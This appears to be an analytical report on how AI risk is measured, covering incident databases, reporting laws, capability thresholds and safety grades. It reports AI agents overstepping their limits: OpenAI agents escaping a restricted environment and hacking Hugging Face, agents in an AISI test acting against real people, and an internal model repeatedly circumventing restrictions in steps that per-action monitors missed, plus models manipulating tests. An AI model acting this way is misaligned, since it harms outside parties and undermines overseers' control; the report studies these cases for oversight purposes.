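The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, supported by 5,300 articles and other documents (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026). Under the current rules, in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without that system. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a criminal who has cloned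 a relative's voice, that counts as near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer does not count if nobody relied on it. Editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

Editors date an incident by when the event happened or, if they don't know that, by when harm first occurred. If they can't establish either date, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report. An incident dated by its first report has a measured reporting delay of zero, even if the harm had gone on for years, so average delays calculated from such records are likely to be too short.

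Some harms have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. Editors also have to decide whether to count the scandal as one incident or thousands.

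The OECD's monitor starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models check about 1,000 AI-related events a day and discard nearly all of them. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit filed months after an accident can therefore look like a second accident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots responded badly to people at risk of self-harm. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

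The OECD's *AI Incidents* reports an exponential increase in incidents in the available data. But the number of news stories can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* compares the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives. A theme's share can grow even if the harm does not, for example when newspapers lose interest in the other themes.

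### Self-driving cars: a check against a fuller record

California's collision records allow a rare check on how well news reports track events. Every company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days, whether or not a journalist noticed it, and must report its total mileage every year. Companies that don't comply face penalties.

Abraham and colleagues studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database and the 565 reports about them, covering July 2014 to February 2025. The average delay between incident and report was 170 days, excluding delays of more than five years. But the curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports pulled the average up.

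They then compared the database's monthly counts with California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. They also used each source separately to sort every month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion".

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.12 |
| Highest correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.20, with a two-month shift; not statistically significant |
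| Months in which both records gave the same phase | 15.3%, compared with 9.7% expected by chance |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement |
| Lasting changes in the collision reports that also appear in the database | 2 of 5 |

A correlation of 0.20 means the database counts account for about 4% of the variation in collisions. If delay were the main problem, shifting one series in time should have made the two match much more closely. A single shift cannot correct delays that range from days to years. But Abraham and colleagues counted incidents in the month they happened, so a late report still went into the right month once it arrived, and delay should mainly have affected the latest months.

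Missing cases are a better explanation. The database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in over half of the months, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month. Journalists rarely write about minor crashes, so the database's editors rarely hear of them. The counts would not match exactly even if both records were complete, because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a human driver was supervising.

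The phase comparison is stricter than it looks because it puts months with no database incidents in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", which the collision reports never produced. The two records therefore could not agree in those months. By the paper's figures, they agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The paper also gives the period as 85 months, although its dates cover only 74, so the exact percentages are doubtful. But correcting the number of months is unlikely to turn such weak agreement into a useful match.

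News coverage can make an incident database misleading, as happened with the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the risk score based on the database rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but a regulator relying on the database would not have seen that the danger from Cruise's cars had almost disappeared.

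Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether the cars were becoming safer, because the count also depends on exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall. This suggests that the cars became safer as they drove more, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

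Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the incidents and judge the phase themselves instead of relying on a formula. When they tried this using only the database, they identified Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023, both of which mattered for risk on the roads. This is a reasonable way to use detailed reports, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would ask experts to judge each month using only the reports available at the time.

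### Deepfakes: fast reports and no full count

Reports of deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) reach the database much sooner. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found that the median delay since 2021 was one day. This is not directly comparable with the 170 days for self-driving cars, which is a mean, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot while hardly changing a median.

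| Delay between incident and report | Self-driving cars, 2014–2025 | Deepfakes, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 170 days | 17 days |
| Median | About 17 days (implied by the fitted curve) | 1 day |

Deepfake reports still arrive much faster on either measure. Part of the difference may come from the periods covered, since deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to reach the database. A deepfake of a politician also becomes public as soon as it starts to spread, whereas a victim of fraud may never tell a journalist. The short delay applies only to deepfakes that made the news, and no mandatory record shows how many did not.

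Abraham and colleagues also tried to find out when deepfakes became a lasting problem. They estimated how many incidents to expect each month based on public interest, measured by Google searches, and the availability of deepfake software, measured by how many users had bookmarked eight popular programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then looked for lasting changes in the gap between expected and actual incidents. Their main analysis found one in March 2022, although the raw count stayed near zero until it surged in 2023.

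The analysis used data up to September 2025, so nobody could have known about the change in March 2022, when knowing would have given an official several months' lead time. The date also depends on how sensitive the method is to small changes. The March 2022 break appeared over the widest range of settings, but at a more sensitive setting the period of highest risk began in January 2023, about when the raw count surged. Bookmark counts are a weak measure of how many people use a program, and an even weaker measure of how many use it to harm others.

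### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for harms with no equivalent of California's mileage records. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, how they are exposed, which harm to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast harm has grown with how fast exposure has grown.

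Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations each year the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source counts either number, so they built estimates from partial data:

1. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
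2. They multiplied the number of users by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who, according to its maker OpenAI, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024 this gives about 51,000 conversations a week.
3. They multiplied the number of conversations by the share of unwanted responses. From OpenAI's published tests, they put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

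| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | Three times as many |
| Conversations with an unwanted response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an unwanted response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

They label this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is rising while harm per conversation is falling. "Escalating" would mean that harm per conversation was rising while exposure was rising or steady. The label describes the trend in risk per use, so it can be misleading without the underlying numbers. In this example, the total number of harmful conversations grew by about two-thirds.

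The incident databases are a poor guide to either trend. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an increase that could be misread as chatbots becoming several times more dangerous. The total number of cases described in those entries is no more reliable. It rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two entries about general patterns of use. Mengesha and colleagues therefore use the databases only to set a minimum for the harm.

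The estimates rest heavily on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied them to two years of conversations and to every company's chatbots, although OpenAI's share of users had fallen from about 80% to 60%. If other companies handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and their chatbots had not improved, the share of unwanted responses would still have fallen, but to about 42% instead of 33%. The levels are less certain than the direction of the trend because OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations. Chatbots may have done better in ordinary ones, and there may have been far fewer than four million unwanted responses.

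Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true figures could differ from their estimates by roughly a factor of 1.5 to 2. It gave a 59% chance that "mitigating" was the right label, a 32% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify, and a 10% chance that the risk was escalating. These percentages are only as reliable as the researchers' own judgement of how large the errors could be.

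This method still involves delay. By these estimates, chatbots' responses improved sharply in August 2025, but outsiders could not calculate this until OpenAI published its figures in October, and they could not compare full years until 2026. Annual totals would also hide a sudden deterioration that companies fixed before the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims may not report failed attempts.

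### What companies must report

Legal duties to report could fill some of these gaps, because companies know about failures that never reach the news. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to file reports. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems. The table gives the EU rules as adopted in 2024 and, for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the deadline the governor announced when signing it in December 2025.

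| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | Companies that supply or use the systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; ten for a death; two for serious disruption of infrastructure | National authorities |
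| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Companies that supply the models | Serious incidents, as above | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
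| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | State officials |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

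The public will learn little from these reports. The text of SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts them from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have no official count of developers' reports. In the EU, separate authorities receive the reports, and Mengesha and colleagues found that no authority has a duty to combine or publish them.

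Confidentiality may encourage companies to write more candidly, because competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read the reports. A high threshold also protects a small office from thousands of trivial reports, among which serious warnings can get lost, as they did with General Motors' ignition switch. But a law that mostly covers disasters will produce very few reports, possibly none in a normal year, which is too few to detect a trend. California's collision reports are useful because they include minor crashes and come with mileage, whereas SB 53 does not require companies to report minor incidents or any measure of use.

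California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it limits how long the developer can wait before telling the government, but not how long it takes to notice the problem. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and therefore report fewer. Regulators may also act slowly even when reports are prompt, as happened with many of the medicines they eventually withdrew.

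### The disclosures of 2026

The reporting threshold in SB 53 soon proved too high to cover a major incident. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, argued that the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill instead of vetoing it.

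OpenAI itself called for an amendment to SB 53 that would "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 22 August 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 18 September 2026). Two months later the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Public knowledge of the incidents therefore led to a political response within months, even though the reporting law had not required a report.

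*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that governments could lock in bad rules if they act too early, but could leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports that advice, since SB 53 did not require a report on one of the year's most informative failures.

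The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the clearest dates for a 2026 incident. During one of its tests in July, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the first unauthorised actions |
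|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 25–28 July | 0–3 |
| Detection | 28 July | 3 |
| First public account | 4 August | 10 |
| Published analysis of the causes | 23 October | 90 |

The detection lag was about three days and the publication lag was seven. Staff stopped the test within an hour of the alert, so the most urgent action came before the public warning. AISI issued that warning before it had an explanation. Waiting for one would have extended the publication lag to 87 days.

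General security monitoring took three days to detect the behaviour, and AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught it sooner. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's delay can be measured because AISI discovered the incident through its own monitoring and chose to publish the dates, but that delay may not be typical. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents of their own by the time of AISI's account. Incidents that organisations fail to detect or don't disclose are missing from the average, so a sample of voluntary disclosures will tend to make detection and publication look faster than they are.

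The incident would probably count as near harm under the AI Incident Database's current rules, because a person outside the test refused to approve malicious code from one of the agents. It would probably not have required a report under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and a government institute, not a developer, ran the test. AISI is now checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. If it finds any, the measured detection lag will grow from days to months or longer.

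## AI capability evaluations and thresholds

Incident databases and mandatory reports record what has already gone wrong. A capability evaluation tests what a model could do, and a developer can run it before anyone outside the company uses the model. Frontier safety frameworks tie the results to safeguards. If a test suggests that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer can add protections or withhold the model before anyone misuses it.

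Rating agencies wait for company accounts, and the NBER committee waits for months of economic data, but an AI developer can get new evidence by rerunning a test. Repeating tests also removes some of the noise that slows other observers. Caution is less disruptive before release, because no customers depend on the model yet. And because the developer has already chosen its response, staff don't have to persuade their colleagues during a scare that the danger warrants one. If the tests work, they should give earlier warning than any record of harm.

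### From a threat to a safeguard

A framework turns a general worry into a decision in several steps. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, as worded in July 2026, is an example:

1. A threat model describes how harm could come about. Here, AI systems take over AI research, and dangerous abilities develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.
2. A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts watch as a stand-in for the risk, with a level that triggers a response. Anthropic watches the rate of progress in its models' overall abilities.
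3. A test measures the indicator. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest one it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
4. The threshold is twice that earlier rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and progress seems likely to speed up further. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.
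5. The planned response includes ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and an outside review of the company's risk report.

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years' worth into one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by nine, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level. The alert is meant to catch a model before it could reach the dangerous level between two rounds of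 tests.

Most of these thresholds are descriptions that somebody has to interpret, but xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numerical limits. It required the company's models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests, and to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure contradict what they say otherwise. Anyone with the test results can tell at once whether a model meets these limits, but someone still has to show that the limits track the danger. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent one-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 14 versions would probably succeed. And a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet the limit.

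### A pause on preliminary evidence

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training because of what its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls "preliminary evidence" that an unreleased model, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to check its safeguards. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had faced a similar choice and waited for more evidence.

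The decision is weaker evidence for capability tests than it first appears, because OpenAI also cited its AI agents' recent hack of Hugging Face, so part of the warning came from an actual attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack, although the hack had made them more urgent. The article also reports that Astra had met the threshold, whereas OpenAI said in its statement only that it might have. Outsiders therefore can't tell when Astra crossed the threshold or how long OpenAI took to notice.

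OpenAI said the new safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. Under the new procedures, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and must pause the work if they can't.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't measure the capability of a model that solves nearly all of it. METR's time horizon has had this problem. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If a model succeeds at almost every task, METR has few failures from which to estimate that length.

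In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too cautious.

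The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone amounted to about 13 months of progress. If a policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached it.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The earlier estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain and came from a different set of tasks, so the two figures are weak evidence of a slowdown, even though nine months of growth at METR's rate would have taken 12 hours to nearly 70. Replacing a test that has become too easy for models improves the newest measurements but makes them harder to compare with older ones.

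METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a software time horizon overstates what models can do in work that requires judgement. But open-ended work is harder to score because people have to assess it, which takes longer than an automatic check and leaves more room for disagreement.

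METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, that would shift the date on which models passed a given horizon by about four months either way. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change as well, but the reanalysis could not test this.

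Equal growth in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to compare how long tasks take people with how hard they are for AI. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement in ability than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold set between two and 30 minutes would give little warning, because a small improvement could carry a model past it.

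Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI does in real work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task their models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements. If Naam is right about real work, a threshold based on the time horizon would be reached early. That is a smaller fault in a warning than in a forecast, but repeated early warnings could still lead people to ignore the threshold.

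METR may not publish a measurement until some time after a model's release, and it skips some models because it lacks capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The rating agencies' mortgage teams were similarly short of staff before 2008.

### Gaps between tests, and weak attempts

Developers also test only at intervals. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a full assessment every three months. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said the three-month cycle forced teams to test often rather than well. The longer interval doubles how long a new ability can go unnoticed.

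The same review found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. More frequent testing would not have solved this problem. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of single attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who allows only one attempt will therefore underestimate how useful the model would be to a criminal who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct result. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, and began tracking such gaps. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Anthropic expects that they may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

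Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, so the longest gaps in reporting concern models that only its own staff use.

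### Use inside the company before release

A test before public release may come too late if the company is already using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model repeatedly got around restrictions, a tendency that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models had usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one kept looking for another way. Some of its steps looked acceptable on their own, so controls that checked one action at a time did not detect what the steps were leading to.

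OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July 2026, so the public learned of the failures only after the company had responded to them.

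OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do, and that limited, monitored use is the best way to find the rest. This is a good argument for starting with limited use, but it means that some warnings come only after a model has had chances to do harm, as they do in an incident database. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has since introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

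Legal and voluntary policies only partly cover internal use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, and the framework applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Like California's deadline for reporting incidents, this promise limits publication lag but not detection lag.

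Outsiders had particular trouble seeing that AI was speeding up AI research. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an assessment by METR that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development), Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that Anthropic had not released. Even METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial.

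Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling, which matches METR's central estimate. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it, though Cotra had not seen the unredacted version. Part of the disagreement is about how sure a company must be that it has met the threshold. An estimate between 1.3 and three cannot prove that progress has doubled, but the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects and has not yet observed. A developer that waited for the whole range to rise above two would recognise the crossing well after it had probably happened.

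### Careful studies of models that are already old

A capability test can show what a model knows, but finding out how much it helps someone in a laboratory requires a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

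This is good evidence that those models did not transform what beginners could do, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect. It had about 76 people in each of two groups. If one in ten people would have finished without AI, AI would have had to raise that share to more than one in four for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The models in the trial were more than half a year old when the results appeared. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that by September 2026 Anthropic was treating the new model as having reached the lower of the company's two biological and chemical thresholds, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon. The trial was still accurate about the models it tested, but people were using different ones by then. Someone who cited it that autumn as evidence that AI was safe would have been describing models more than a year out of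 date.

In May 2025, without waiting for such a study, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, though it had not established that it had. The protections include filters against dangerous requests and better security to prevent theft of the model.

Hong and colleagues' result could make that decision look like a false alarm, just as the early American housing warnings looked wrong in Greenwood and colleagues' test. But if Anthropic had waited for the trial, it would have lost nine months and then had a reason to wait longer, while its models kept improving. When a danger is growing quickly, a precaution that starts too early may need to last only a little longer than one that starts on time.

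Anthropic took a similar approach to its threshold for research automation. When it became harder to show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, including models it judged to be below the threshold. The safeguard therefore did not depend on a judgement that the company itself considered too subjective.

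The higher biological threshold is harder to test. To reach it, a model would have to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

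Steady progress can produce a sudden change. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the whole project in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35%, and at 95% in 60%. Someone who tests only complete projects will see almost no success and then a jump. Measuring each step would reveal the improvement much earlier, but the tester has to know which steps matter. Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore most serious for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

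### Whether developers moved the thresholds

Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly as its models have improved. The changes and reasons below come from the current policy's changelog and introduction, and from Anthropic's page of updates.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards, only more testing | At the level first chosen, the ability would not require those safeguards |
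| October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier to come from users who get past its filters |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry | If one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace |
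| April 2026 | "Doubling" means faster progress in AI, not more productive researchers | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 2026 | AI research is not over the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI | The threshold should capture the start of an accelerating cycle |

Several of these changes made a threshold harder to reach or weakened the consequences of reaching it. The insider change took effect eight days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic wrote at the time that its 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the threshold or had the required safeguards. In the current policy, Anthropic says that it cannot commit to unilaterally following its industry-wide recommendations. In April and July 2026, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research, a few months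 before telling investors that it might soon meet that threshold.

But some revisions tightened the policy. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and a new one for weapons in March 2025. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of its board, the power to request an outside review. The reasons for the revisions are also plausible. A definition written years ahead is likely to have flaws that nobody notices until a model comes close to meeting it, and keeping a bad threshold would produce false alarms. The July change, for instance, settled a case that the old wording had left open.

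This history doesn't show why Anthropic made the changes. An honest correction and a convenient one would both tend to come when models approach a threshold, because people examine the wording most closely then. A developer can change the definition of its own indicator, which goes further than a bank managing its arrears figures. Anthropic's changelog at least makes the revisions visible.

### Developers as their own examiners

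Developers run many of these tests on their own models and decide what the results mean, whereas a borrower that pays for a credit rating has to get it from another company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a group of company leaders that reviews the test reports and recommends what to do. Senior management can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

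Self-assessment has a practical advantage, because the developer has the model first and knows most about it. An outside examiner without the same access would be slower. When METR investigated Anthropic, the company gave it internal data on its training, forecasts and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In return, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

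METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore have an outside group's conclusions but cannot check most of the evidence for them. If other experts repeat those conclusions, their agreement will add little, much as analysts' reports add little in an information cascade.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public risk report omits important information. The trust can also ask for one. Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so the requirement did not take effect, even though METR's central estimate was already at the threshold. A company in this position has a reason to recognise the crossing late. There is no evidence that Anthropic delayed for that reason, and it had given METR access to its records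 without waiting for the requirement to apply.

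## Safety grades, expert reports, forecasts and prices as signals of AI risk

METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read its internal data. Most other outsiders have to rely on published grades and reports, which resemble credit ratings and official statistics, or on forecasts and prices, which show what people expect.

### Grades twice a year

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in summer 2026. Its staff gather evidence on each company's practices in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Outside experts then grade the areas they know best and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the six area grades.

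For the summer edition, the institute emailed its survey to companies on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Axios reported the grades on 7 July 2026, when the newest evidence was 34 days old. The day before, the newest evidence behind a company's grade was almost eight months old, because the previous edition had stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, that previous edition missed two major models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

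Old evidence is less of a problem for safety grades than for capability tests, because a whistleblowing policy, for example, may stay the same for years. But Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, after the graders had stopped collecting evidence, so the grades could not reflect the change.

Small differences in the grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the results table shows it falling from C+ to C, though the text beside the table still lists it as a C+. If three or four reviewers had each raised one grade by one step, OpenAI would have kept its C+.

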